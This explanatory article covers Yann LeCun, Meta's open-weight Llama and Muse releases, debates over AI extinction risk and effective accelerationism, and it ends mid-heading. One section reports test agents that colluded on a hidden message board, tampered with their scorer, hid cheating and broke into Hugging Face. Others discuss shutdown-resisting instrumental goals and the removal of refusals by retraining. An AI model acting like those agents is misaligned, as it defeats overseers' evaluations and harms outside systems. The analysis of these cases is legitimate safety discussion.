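# Yann LeCun, Meta's open AI models and effective accelerationism

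## LeCun, Meta's Llama models and the accelerationist movement

Yann LeCun (born 1960) is a French-American computer scientist and one of the founders of deep learning, the method of training many-layered artificial neural networks that underlies nearly all of today's AI. After joining Bell Labs in 1988, he developed convolutional neural networks, a design for recognising images that banks later used to read cheques. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He has taught at New York University since 2003, and from 2013 until late 2025 he also worked at Facebook, now Meta, where he founded the research laboratory FAIR and became chief AI scientist. Hinton and Bengio now warn that AI could wipe out humanity, a fear LeCun rejects more loudly than almost any other scientist of his standing.

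Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a movement whose supporters want technology, above all AI, to advance as fast as possible. Four pseudonymous writers set out its ideas in an online newsletter in May 2022. One of them, "Beff Jezos", was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist and former Google quantum computing engineer, whom Forbes identified in December 2023. The name plays on effective altruism (EA), a movement for doing the most good by using evidence and reasoning, part of which prioritizes the risk of AI catastrophe. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen supports e/acc and put the term in his social media profile. In October 2023 he published a "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which several newspapers read as a statement of the movement's views. Andreessen joined Facebook's board in 2008 and sat on it throughout the Llama releases, though this alone does not show that he shaped them.

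LeCun refused the accelerationist label, but in practice he was on the movement's side, largely because of Llama, a family of AI models that Meta let people download and run themselves.

### What releasing the weights allows

Llama is a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained mainly to predict text. An LLM consists of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the predictions are good. A company that owns a model can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets other people's software send requests to the model. The company can then watch for misuse, close an account or withdraw the model. If it publishes the weights instead, anyone with enough computing power can run the model in private, study its inner workings and train it further.

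*How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (Goldman, 2024) gives two examples of how companies can use that freedom. A law firm can train a specialised legal model and own the result, and a health care company can keep the control over its data that it needs to comply with American privacy law.

It also makes a release irreversible. Once people have copied the file, the publisher cannot delete their copies, and any flaw found later remains in them. What a model has learned about refusing dangerous requests is stored in the same weights, so a user who can retrain the model can also remove the refusals. The licence still applies, but it restrains only people who respect it or whom a court can reach. In November 2024 Reuters reported that China's army had built military applications on an early Llama model. Meta's terms forbade military use, but the company had no technical means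 of stopping it.

LeCun and Meta called Llama "open source". That term has a settled meaning in software, maintained by the Open Source Initiative. The licence must let anyone use the program for any purpose, and people must have what they need to study and change it. Llama's licence shut out the largest competitors and listed forbidden uses, and Meta withheld the training data. In October 2024 the Initiative accused Meta of "polluting" the term and pointed out that Google and Microsoft had switched to "open weights" for such models. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, compared the critics to people who insist that only vinyl counts as good music, and told Goldman that only a handful of low-performing models would meet the strict definition. Clegg may have been right about that, but the missing data still matters because outsiders can modify Llama without being able to rebuild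 it or check what went into it.

### The Llama releases

The main releases differed in size and, to a lesser extent, in their terms.

| Release | Date | Parameters (billions) | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | February 2023 | 7, 13, 33, 65 | Researchers only, on application; no commercial use |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | 7, 13, 70 | Free for research and business; companies with over 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission; no use of outputs to improve other LLMs |
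| Llama 3 | April 2024 | 8, 70 | As for Llama 2, plus a compulsory "Built with Meta Llama 3" label |
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | 8, 70, 405 | 700 million limit and label stay; outputs may train other models if their names begin with "Llama" |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | 109 (Scout), 400 (Maverick) | As for Llama 3.1, but no licence for individuals or companies based in the EU |

Meta limited its first LLaMA release to approved researchers because of a bad experience with Galactica, an LLM trained on scientific texts. FAIR had released Galactica's weights and a public demonstration in November 2022. The model invented research papers and described the benefits of eating crushed glass, and Meta's researchers took the demonstration down after three days of criticism. OpenAI launched ChatGPT twelve days later. When people asked LeCun why access to LLaMA was restricted, he answered on X that last time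 "people threw vitriol at our face".

The restriction failed within weeks, when someone leaked the full model. Copies spread through the message board 4chan and other online communities, and Meta sent takedown requests to the sites that hosted them. Jeffrey Ladish, a cybersecurity researcher, predicted waves of personalised spam and phishing. In June 2023 two US senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, about the danger of fraud, malware and harassment.

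The leak also revealed strong demand from developers and researchers, which, according to Goldman, surprised LeCun and other Meta leaders. Zuckerberg, LeCun and the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, received messages urging an open release, and the leaders began holding weekly calls about what to do with Llama 2. LeCun and Joelle Pineau, who ran FAIR, wanted a wide release. Meta lagged badly behind its rivals, and they expected outside developers to improve the model faster and more cheaply than Meta could alone. Other executives asked how Meta could ever charge for something it had given away, and who would be legally liable if someone used the model for a hacking spree. After hearing all sides, Zuckerberg decided to release it. LeCun remembers him saying, "Okay, we're just going to do it."

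Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023 and Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024. The largest version of Llama 3.1 matched or beat the best proprietary models from OpenAI and Anthropic on several benchmarks. No company had previously published the weights of a model so close to the state of the art. Zuckerberg published an open letter with the release, arguing that open source was the path forward for AI, and told investors that month that open models would become the industry standard, as the free operating system Linux had.

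### Who decided, and what Meta stood to gain

LeCun advocated for open models at Meta, but Zuckerberg decided to release them. Before taking the job in 2013, LeCun first asked Zuckerberg whether Facebook would publish its AI research, and Zuckerberg's answer led FAIR to work openly for a decade. LeCun later argued inside the company for releasing Llama 2, and in public he defended open models as a guard against a few firms controlling everyone's access to information. FAIR researchers built the first LLaMA, but after its release Zuckerberg moved the engineering away from LeCun, assembling a separate generative AI team under Ahmad Al-Dahle, a former Apple executive, to develop the models and put them into products quickly. LeCun defended the free release of LLMs during these years even though he regarded them, scientifically, as a dead end on the path to human-level intelligence.

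Zuckerberg's stated principle was that openness drives innovation because more people can build. In his 2024 letter, he was also frank about his business reasons. He wrote that because Meta earns its money from advertising, releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue, sustainability, or ability to invest in research" as it would for companies that sell access to models. He also never wanted to depend on a competitor's closed system again. Apple and Google control the app stores through which Meta reaches most of its users, and Zuckerberg had resented their rules for years. Patrick Wendell of the data company Databricks told Goldman that the strategy was to commoditise the market, since no rival can build a monopoly on a better model if a good one costs nothing. Shweta Khajuria, an analyst at Wolfe Research, thought outside developers' work on Llama had let Meta catch up much sooner.

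Meta expected to spend up to $40 billion on capital investment in 2024, and Abhishek Nagaraj, a business school professor at Berkeley, called the free release "hard to justify" on purely economic grounds. But the commercial case explains the timing better than principle does. Meta was trailing its competitors in 2023, and a trailing company has little to lose by giving its model away and can hurt the leaders by doing so.

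Releasing Llama openly certainly earned Zuckerberg a great deal of goodwill from developers. In 2022 he was mocked for his bet on virtual reality, after years of blame for political polarisation and harm to teenagers. By 2024 many developers saw him as their champion, as The Star's *How AI made Mark Zuckerberg popular again in Silicon Valley* reported. One of them, the programmer Jeffrey Emanuel, had worried that the technology would stay within a small circle when Meta first offered its model by invitation to a few academics. By November 2024 people had downloaded Llama models more than 600 million times. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, estimated that over 90 per cent of the open models in use derived from Llama. He added that programmers knew Zuckerberg had "corporate realities that will distort his messaging", but accepted this because they needed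 the models.

Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and later became one of the largest funders of AI safety research, told Goldman that he did not oppose open LLMs as such but thought it wrong "to keep releasing ever more powerful versions".

### Llama 4 and LeCun's departure

Meta's run of success ended with Llama 4, which it released on 5 April 2025 to a middling reception. Critics soon alleged that Meta had trained the model on the answers to the tests used to rank it. A Meta AI executive denied this at the time, saying "that's simply not true and we would never do that" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). LeCun later told the Financial Times that the team had fudged the results a little by using different versions of the model for different tests, and that Zuckerberg had lost confidence in everyone involved. This is different from training on the answers, but LeCun was still conceding that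 the published scores made the model look better than it was.

Zuckerberg responded by rebuilding Meta's AI effort around new people. In June 2025, as *Life After Llama* recounts, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, which prepares training data, made Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang its chief AI officer, and recruited researchers with pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The new organisation was called Meta Superintelligence Labs, and LeCun, who had reported to the chief product officer, now reported to Wang. Zuckerberg had presented open release as the safer course in 2024, but in a July 2025 letter on "personal superintelligence" he wrote that such systems would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source.

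On 19 November 2025 LeCun confirmed that he was leaving Meta. The disagreement he has described in public was more about the direction of research than the release of weights. He told the Financial Times that many people at Meta would have preferred that he not call LLMs a dead end on the way to superintelligence, and Meta had just staked its future on LLMs. His new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs), builds world models, which are systems that learn to predict what will happen in the physical world, including the results of their own actions. Meta had already used the phrase "advanced machine intelligence" as its preferred term for humanlike AI. Alex LeBrun is the company's chief executive and LeCun is its executive chair. In March 2026 AMI Labs announced that it had raised $1.03 billion, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money.

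### The Muse models: closed, then partly open

Meta launched Muse Spark, the reorganised laboratory's first product, on 8 April 2026 without releasing its weights, which seemed to end the Llama policy. Meta offered API access only to chosen partners, as a "private preview", and Fortune (2026) said this made the model more closed than the paid models of Meta's rivals. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called it a clean break from Llama but noted Zuckerberg's promise that the Muse family would include open models.

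Meta partly kept the promise on 10 August 2026, when it released Muse Glimmer, a model of 30 billion parameters small enough to run on a single graphics processor. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) lists the model's licence as Apache 2.0, a standard open source licence without Llama's limit on large companies or its list of forbidden uses. Meta said on the same day that it would release the weights of the much larger Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, and Zuckerberg published an essay of more than 6,000 words on AI and power. In the essay, quoted at length in Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2*, he presents "balance of power as the foundation of safety" and opposes restrictions on foreign open models. He also defends distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, as an instance of the principle "that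 you can learn from anything you can observe". Llama 2's licence had forbidden developers to use that model's outputs to train a competing LLM.

Constellation Research thought Meta had business reasons for returning to openness. The cost of running AI had surged, corporate customers wanted models under their own control, and Meta, with its advertising income, could put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic by giving away what they sell. Meta's motives in 2023 were similar. LeCun had by then been gone for most of a year, which suggests that Meta's openness never depended on his advocacy as much as his prominence made it seem.

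Meta's larger release, Muse Spark Open, came on 15 October, with weights available for download (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). The model has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time. Its licence terms are stricter than Glimmer's. Riley (2026) reports in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* that developers may adapt the model or build it into their own software without a fee, but a company that sells it as a hosted service needs a separate agreement once its revenue passes $20 million in twelve months. Products must carry a label, and the licence prohibits military and critical infrastructure uses.

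Meta's best models stayed closed. Three days earlier, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) had introduced the stronger Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, available through Meta's API and its coding product. Meta intends to keep Wonder proprietary, and Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Wang cited security and performance. The public Spark weights are also a version behind, since they derive from version 1.2 and Meta offers developers version 1.3 through its API. In July 2024 anyone who accepted the licence could download Meta's most capable model. Zuckerberg could say then that free release cost Meta no revenue, because Meta did not sell access to its models. Meta now sells access, and the $20 million clause applies to the companies that would compete with it for those sales.

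## LeCun's case against AI extinction fears, and the replies

LeCun's defence of free release depends on his view that AI does not threaten human survival. If it did, few people would want to give its most capable versions to anyone with a fast enough computer. LeCun called the possibility of extinction "preposterous" in a January 2024 interview with TIME, and he told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that it did not worry him "at all". In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with a Google executive, he says he has no doubt that machines will one day match people in every domain, including science. But he thinks this will take a different kind of AI, that it will happen gradually, and that engineers will stay in control.

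### Why LeCun thinks language models will stall

An LLM gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. LeCun thinks this works because the vocabulary is finite, whereas nobody can list all the possible futures of a physical scene. At the UN's Open Source Week in New York on 23 June 2026, according to the UN's transcript, he imagined a camera panning slowly across the hall. A system could predict that the camera will keep turning, but nothing in the footage shows what the people in the remaining seats look like. His alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), learns a simplified description of the scene, such as people sitting in rows, and predicts only that. He hopes to build world models this way and use them for planning.

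He also bases an argument on how much more data a child takes in than an LLM. He told TIME that 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) of training text, at about two bytes each, come to 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and at 20 megabytes a second the optic nerve has carried roughly 10¹⁵ bytes in that time, about 50 times as much. The interviewer objected that the text holds the recorded history of human knowledge, while a child's eyes mostly supply basic facts about objects and space. LeCun replied that most human knowledge never gets written down. He may be right, but the byte count is weak evidence for that, because one moment of vision is nearly identical to the next.

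A better reply to LeCun is that AI companies no longer build pure LLMs. He told Manyika that a pure LLM does no search, meaning it produces an answer without comparing alternatives. He then acknowledged that some newer systems generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best, which he called "a very primitive form" of search. If developers can add search, memory and software tools to a language model, we can't infer much from the limits of a pure LLM about what they will be unable to build.

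### The record of 2026

In January 2024 LeCun told TIME that LLMs could not really reason and that existing systems could not invent new things. By June 2026 he allowed two exceptions, telling the UN audience that LLMs were smart only in coding and mathematics, where they "can invent new things a little bit". He explained that reasoning in these fields is closely tied to language, and that a model can improve by practising because a computer can automatically check whether a program or proof is correct.

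LeCun's "a little bit" was soon out of date. In September OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, which Live Science covered in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026). In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. LeCun badly underestimated how far LLMs would go in mathematics, though he was right that they could make discoveries there.

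Proteins are harder for LeCun to explain. He told Manyika that the AI models that work well for proteins are "really specialized". In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its general-purpose models had designed new proteins by reasoning and writing code, and that laboratory tests showed evidence of binding across five targets. About 11 per cent of the designs bound, according to UA.News in *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (November 2026). LeCun has a partial defence, since specialised models helped supply sequences and choose candidates, and he had told the UN that proteins, like text, are sequences of discrete symbols, which LLMs handle well. But no computer can check a protein the way it checks a proof, so the result lies outside his two exceptions.

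It also weakens one of his reassurances about safety. LeCun played down the fear that LLMs could help someone make a biological weapon by telling the UN that they almost never provide information that a library lacks. But a newly designed protein is not in any library. His other point, that building such a weapon is far harder than finding a recipe, still stands.

LeCun's best evidence is how little robots can do. In Seoul in October, he observed that AI can prove theorems while robots still struggle with chores that a ten-year-old manages without training (Jo, 2026, *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world*). Yet a system that cannot do these chores could do great damage through computer networks, or speed up the research that leads to better systems, including world models. LeCun's own timetable is also not very long. In 2025 he thought human-level AI possible within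 five to ten years, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*; at the UN he said "a number of years, perhaps decades". Even if he is right about LLMs, he has to explain why the systems that replace them will be safe.

### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

LeCun argues that intelligence does not by itself create a desire to dominate. If the smartest people wanted to dominate others, he told the Financial Times in October 2023, Einstein and other scientists would have been rich and powerful, but they were neither. He thinks humans evolved a drive for influence because they live in groups with hierarchies, and that orangutans lack it because they are not social. He told TIME that people will set the machines' goals, and that it would be stupid to give machines a drive to dominate because they would be impossible to sell.

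Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, replies that a machine can resist human control without any such drive. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off because, as Russell puts it, "You can't fetch the coffee when you're dead." Safety researchers use the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that, for almost any goal, it helps to keep running, gain resources and prevent others from changing the goal. Einstein could do physics without controlling anyone, and he had ordinary human sympathies. A powerful machine might have a goal that is easier to reach by controlling people, and it might lack those sympathies.

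Russell and LeCun argued about this on Facebook in 2019. Russell described a simple mathematical model in which a machine earns reward only for fetching coffee, a person might switch it off, and the machine has a button that disables the person. The plan with the highest expected reward includes pressing the button. LeCun answered that only very foolish engineers would build such a machine without penalties for harming people, and that they could add more penalties as problems came up. The two men mostly agreed about what a machine without such penalties would do, but disagreed about how hard it is to write penalties that prevent harm.

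### Objective-driven AI

LeCun set out a design for such a machine in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, and now calls the approach objective-driven AI. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes six modules. A perception module estimates the current state of the world. An actor proposes sequences of actions, a world model predicts the result of each, and a cost module scores the results, giving worse ones higher scores. The actor searches for the sequence with the lowest cost. A short-term memory stores past states and their costs, and a configurator sets up the other modules for each task.

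The cost module has two parts, as *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) explains. Designers fix the intrinsic cost, which training cannot change. A second part, the critic, learns to predict what the intrinsic cost will be later on. For safety, LeCun adds "guardrail" costs to the cost of the task itself. In the simplest version, the system chooses the plan *a* that minimises

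T(s(a)) + G(s(a)),

where s(a) is the outcome that the world model predicts for the plan, T is the task cost and G is the safety cost.

Suppose a hospital robot has to deliver medicine. Plan A is to drive fast through a swing door, and plan B is to take a longer corridor. A patient is standing behind the door.

| Plan | Task cost | Safety cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, if the robot foresees the collision | 1 | 10 | 11 |
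| B | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| A, if the robot does not foresee the collision | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the world model predicts the collision, B has the lower cost, 3 against 11, and the robot takes the corridor. This is an advantage over an LLM. Companies train LLMs to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding prompts that get round the training. In LeCun's design, the safety cost is part of every choice of plan, and rewording a request does not remove it.

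If the world model misses the patient, plan A's safety cost is 0 and A wins by 1 to 3. The guardrail is working as designed, but it can only act on harm that the system predicts. LeCun accepted this condition when he told the UN that the guardrails would prevent unsafe behaviour "assuming their world model is accurate". In slides for a lecture at MIT, LeCun (2023) suggested that a system unsure of an outcome could plan for the worst case. A robot that predicts someone might be behind the door would then give plan A its full safety cost. This does not help with dangers missing from the world model, and a very capable machine would probably meet more of those because it would act in ways nobody has tried.

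Adding the costs together also lets the system trade away safety. If the corridor were so slow that plan B's task cost rose to 12, the robot would choose the collision, whose total cost is 11, even though it had predicted the harm. Designers could forbid such plans outright, but they would still have to define harm in terms a machine can measure.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks nobody knows how to write that definition. His *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023) points out that LeCun's paper gives the subject only a few phrases. The paper suggests drives such as hunger, pain and curiosity, along with pleasure at human company, praise and joy. Byrnes argues that drives like hunger, pain and curiosity would make a machine seek power. A robot driven to keep its battery full has a reason to secure a supply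 that humans cannot cut off. He adds that removing these drives would not be enough, because an ordinary goal like designing a better solar cell also gives a machine reasons to seek power.

For the friendlier drives, Byrnes imagines engineers asking people to rate video frames for signs of human happiness, then training a network on the ratings and fixing it in place as part of the intrinsic cost. A machine could score very well by strapping people to beds and keeping them on a heroin drip, since they would be full of joy and praise. The search for low-cost plans makes this problem worse, because a planner that considers enough plans will find and choose those the network wrongly scores as good. In the hospital example, that would be a plan whose harm the robot predicts correctly but scores as 0.

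Byrnes urges LeCun to work on the problem and does not say it is insoluble. One response, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, proposes changes to the architecture that might meet the objections. There is little practical evidence either way, because the existing systems are tiny. *Traj-LeWM* (2026) describes a planner with about 18 million parameters, built on LeWorldModel, a world model that LeCun helped develop. By comparison, Meta's Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters.

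### Jet engines and gradual progress

LeCun does not think he needs to know yet how to make human-level AI safe. He told the BBC in June 2023 that asking this is like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody had yet invented the turbojet, and engineers later made it extremely reliable. In Seoul he said that with proper safety standards, developing AI would be safer than building jets, according to a Korean report by Park (2026), *Yann LeCun: "AI ruling humanity is science fiction"*. He also said that AI advances step by step in many fields, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear and take over.

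Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disputes the comparison in *AGI Ruin* (2022). Aircraft engineers learned from crashes because people elsewhere survived to study them. Yudkowsky argues that people must get dangerously capable AI right on the first try, because a failure could leave nobody to correct it. In a related argument, Byrnes writes that if someone proposed to engineer a new intelligent species and left its attitude to humans for later, the sensible response would be to stop until that question was answered.

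Gradual progress would help LeCun's case if small failures gave fair warning of large ones and developers acted on those warnings. Events in the summer of 2026 tested this assumption.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about this and similar incidents, which he called "totally preventable". He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", but the sandboxes meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed". He added that many AI labs do not understand cybersecurity.

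METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, investigated the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt (2026) summarises their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had placed in separate sandboxes, used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat, and about 700 joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. They also tried to hide evidence of cheating from the scorer, but they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

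The investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, so it neither supports nor contradicts LeCun's claim about the sandboxes, which may well be right. He had also warned in January that agents built on LLMs were "a recipe for disaster", according to Stellar Moments' *Yann LeCun* (2026). His claim that the agents did as they were told is much weaker. OpenAI had asked them to solve test problems, and nobody had asked them to attack another company. If LeCun meant that they were pursuing a high score, the incident is a small example of what Russell described: the agents had no evident wish for power, but they sought access to other people's computers because it would help them reach their goal.

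METR wants companies to investigate such motives and how they arise in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. Better sandboxes would have contained these agents but would not have changed what they were trying to do.

### Good AI against bad AI

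LeCun accepts that some people will build or use AI badly. "It's my good AI against your bad AI," he told TIME, comparing the good systems to police and armies. He thinks the best protection is to spread the technology widely so that the well-intentioned majority stays ahead. He told the UN that a model that can find weaknesses in computer systems also lets defenders repair them, and that the good guys were "certainly" faster, smarter and more numerous.

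TIME's interviewer pointed out that the police have a legal monopoly on force, and that nobody would have such a monopoly in a world of open models. LeCun replied that Americans can buy guns anywhere. When the interviewer asked whether that was going well, he said guns were a much bigger danger to Americans than AI.

Outnumbering attackers helps less when attack is easier than defence. In computer security, defenders have to find and fix every weakness, including those in old equipment that nobody maintains, while an attacker needs only one. With a new disease, there may be nothing to fix, and defenders may face a long wait for a vaccine. LeCun's argument is strongest for software, where the same tool helps both attackers and defenders.

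It also assumes that the defenders' AI is reliably good. If common training methods produce the same faults in many systems, those systems may fail together. At Hugging Face, hundreds of agents joined in, whereas LeCun's argument implies that some would have resisted. This is limited evidence, since most of the agents ran on the same model and OpenAI had not deployed them as guards. But many companies now run large numbers of copies of one model.

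### Concentrated power and open models

LeCun worries most about a few companies controlling AI. He told the UN that people will soon get nearly all their information through AI assistants, and that every AI system is biased. In his view, if a handful of firms in the United States and China own the assistants, they will have great influence over culture, political opinion and democracy. He wants many different assistants for the same reason a country needs a diverse press. He compared restricting AI on security grounds to restricting the printing press in the fifteenth century.

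Most countries cannot afford to build a leading model alone. LeCun therefore started Project Tapestry with the AI Alliance, a non-profit that promotes open source AI. Participants would train one shared model on their own data and computers and exchange only its parameters, so nobody has to hand over data. Each could then adapt the model to its own language and values.

Events in June 2026 helped his case. Citing national security, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two most powerful models, as the French start-up news site Maddyness reported. Foreign customers lost access without having a say, and nobody could have taken away a model already on their own machines.

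LeCun told the UN that Bengio worries much more than he does about misuse, including by AI companies chasing profit. LeCun doubted that Bengio was right about the companies, but said open platforms were the solution anyway. His doubt is odd, given that he thinks it too dangerous to let the same companies control what people read. Open models would reduce the companies' power, as both men might wish, but they would do nothing to prevent the other misuse Bengio fears and could make it easier.

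LeCun's support for openness also conflicts with his safety design. His 2022 paper requires the intrinsic cost to be immutable and closed to outside modification, to prevent drift towards bad behaviour, but anyone who downloads an open model can modify it. A user with the hospital robot's software could set the safety cost to zero, and the robot would then choose plan A, at a cost of 1 against 3, even with the patient in plain view. LeCun told TIME in 2024 that open release would remain right even as AI approached human level. He would then have to rely on good AI to stop altered copies of systems that powerful.

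## What accelerationists believe and where LeCun disagrees

LeCun wants AI to spread because he thinks people can keep control of it. Accelerationists also want it to spread, but they start from a theory about physics and draw some conclusions that LeCun does not accept.

Guillaume Verdon has given two accounts of how e/acc began. In an online discussion in March 2023 (diyhpl.us, *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, 2023), he said that he met the pseudonymous writer bayeslord and a few others in Twitter audio chats, and that they bonded by mocking effective altruists, AI safety and what he called the "hallmonitor complex" of people who want to control everyone else. In an interview that December (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*), he gave a more serious reason. He had seen pessimism about technology spreading in late 2021 and early 2022, and he thought it would be self-fulfilling,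 because people who expect the future to be worse stop trying to improve it.

### Energy and growth

The movement's most detailed statement of its principles is *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) published two months after the first newsletter posts. They begin with dissipative adaptation, an idea from the physicist Jeremy England. When energy flows through matter, the matter tends to settle into arrangements that are good at absorbing energy and giving it off as heat. Jezos and bayeslord consider life one such arrangement. In their account, living things multiply because more copies use more energy, and intelligence helps them find it. They describe companies and states as larger organisms made of people, and capitalism as a form of intelligence that moves resources to whichever organisms use them best.

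The physics behind this is a theorem about how likely a process is to run forwards rather than backwards. In surroundings at temperature T,

P(forwards) / P(backwards) = exp(Q / kT),

where Q is the heat that the process releases and k is a physical constant. A process that releases heat of 10 kT is about 22,000 times likelier to happen than to undo itself. Verdon and bayeslord conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more energy. The theorem does not support so much. It explains why ash does not turn back into wood, but it gives no reason to think that a civilisation that burns more wood will outlast a thriftier one.

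They then turn the tendency into a goal, writing that e/acc aims to follow the "will of the universe" towards larger and smarter civilisations. One reader replied beneath the post with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because nature intends her body to nourish new life. In the interview, Verdon answered this kind of objection by saying that people may not believe in gravity but have to obey it anyway. But if a society can choose to slow down, as accelerationists fear, then acceleration is not unavoidable in the way gravity is, and they need a moral argument for it.

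Verdon argues that growth would allow many more people to live, and that people alive today owe it to them to bring that future about. Some effective altruists make a similar argument for preventing human extinction. The argument supports speed only if speed does not make extinction much more likely, so it depends on how the dispute about risk is resolved.

He also thinks e/acc has a better measure of progress than effective altruism. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that a movement that counts pleasure and suffering could approve of people scrolling through TikTok forever, whereas energy is a physical quantity that nobody can game. Accelerationists therefore talk of climbing the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the power they use. A Type I civilisation uses as much power as the Earth receives from the sun, roughly 9,000 times what humanity uses now. Their other stated goals are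 a growing population and economy, artificial general intelligence and travel to other planets and stars. Energy use is easy to measure, but it is also easy to game, since running a heater in an empty house raises it. It also falls when a more efficient computer does the same work.

### Competition as the safeguard

The case for competition comes from biology. According to Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, the average fitness of a population rises at a rate equal to the variance in fitness among its members. Suppose two firms of equal size grow at 0 and 10 per cent a year. Their average growth rate is 5 per cent, and it rises at first by about a quarter of a percentage point a year, because the faster firm makes up a growing share of the total. If both firms grew at 5 per cent, the average would stay at 5 per cent.

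Verdon and bayeslord infer that a society should let people try many different things, and that heavy regulation slows progress by making everyone behave alike. They add that no central authority can know enough to steer something as chaotic as an economy, and that corruption at the top of a hierarchy damages everything below.

Verdon applied this to AI safety in the Fridman interview. He thinks that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does. Businesses would then refuse to buy unreliable models, and independent auditors would appear because buyers would want proof. Over time the market would tame AI much as people bred wolves into dogs. When Fridman read him a proposal from Hinton, Bengio and others that companies and governments spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, Verdon called the figure arbitrary.

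But "fitness" in Fisher's theorem means only success at multiplying, so a firm that cheats its customers and gets away with it counts as fit. Fridman raised an argument by Dan Hendrycks, a safety researcher who agrees that AI develops by a kind of evolution but fears that evolution will favour machines over people. Verdon replied that people decide which systems to run, so selection favours the useful ones, but this holds only as long as people make that decision. Liability has a similar limit. It cannot deter a disaster so large that the company could never pay for it, or one that leaves nobody to sue.

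Verdon's main fear is central control of AI. He said one of the biggest existential risks is that a few companies will ally with a government to keep AI to themselves. His example of central control was OpenAI, where a handful of directors dismissed the chief executive in November 2023 and nearly brought down the company. Quantum computers protect information by spreading it over many parts so that no single fault destroys it. Verdon, who used to work in quantum computing, wants power over AI spread out in the same way. He calls for "separation of AI and state" and for open models that stay close behind the best closed ones.

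He refuses to estimate the probability that AI will kill most people because, he says, the future is too chaotic to predict. The same reasoning should make him doubt his own claims that tyranny is much more likely than the disasters safety researchers describe, and that the laws of physics favour a grander future.

### A movement without members

Nobody has to accept all of this to be an accelerationist. Verdon says e/acc has no formal organisation and that anyone may "fork" it, as programmers do when they copy and change software. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a version called d/acc, which Verdon sees as a middle way between e/acc and AI safety. A sympathiser writing in Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* likes the movement's libertarianism but is "more moderate in practice". One contributor to the LessWrong discussion *What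 is up with e/acc* describes most supporters as apolitical people who expect new technology to make life longer and better. Another replies that many of them talk openly of AI as humanity's successor.

LeCun could probably have fit into so loose a movement, but he did not want to. When Wired asked him in December 2023 whether he was an accelerationist, he said no, rejecting such labels and what he called "purity cycles". A few weeks earlier, he had used almost the same phrase about the other side. In posts on X, available in a dataset on Hugging Face, he wrote that effective altruism had fallen down "a kind of purity spiral", in which members of a group compete to hold its beliefs in ever more extreme form. He also approved of the tenets of a mock "AI Centrist Party", one of which was that worrying about AI risk is reasonable.

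LeCun's refusal shows that he did not want to belong, but judging how far he disagreed requires comparing his statements with those of particular accelerationists, mainly Verdon and Marc Andreessen. Andreessen did adopt the label, posting "E/acc!" on the weekend of the OpenAI crisis (Fortune, 2023).

### Humans and their successors

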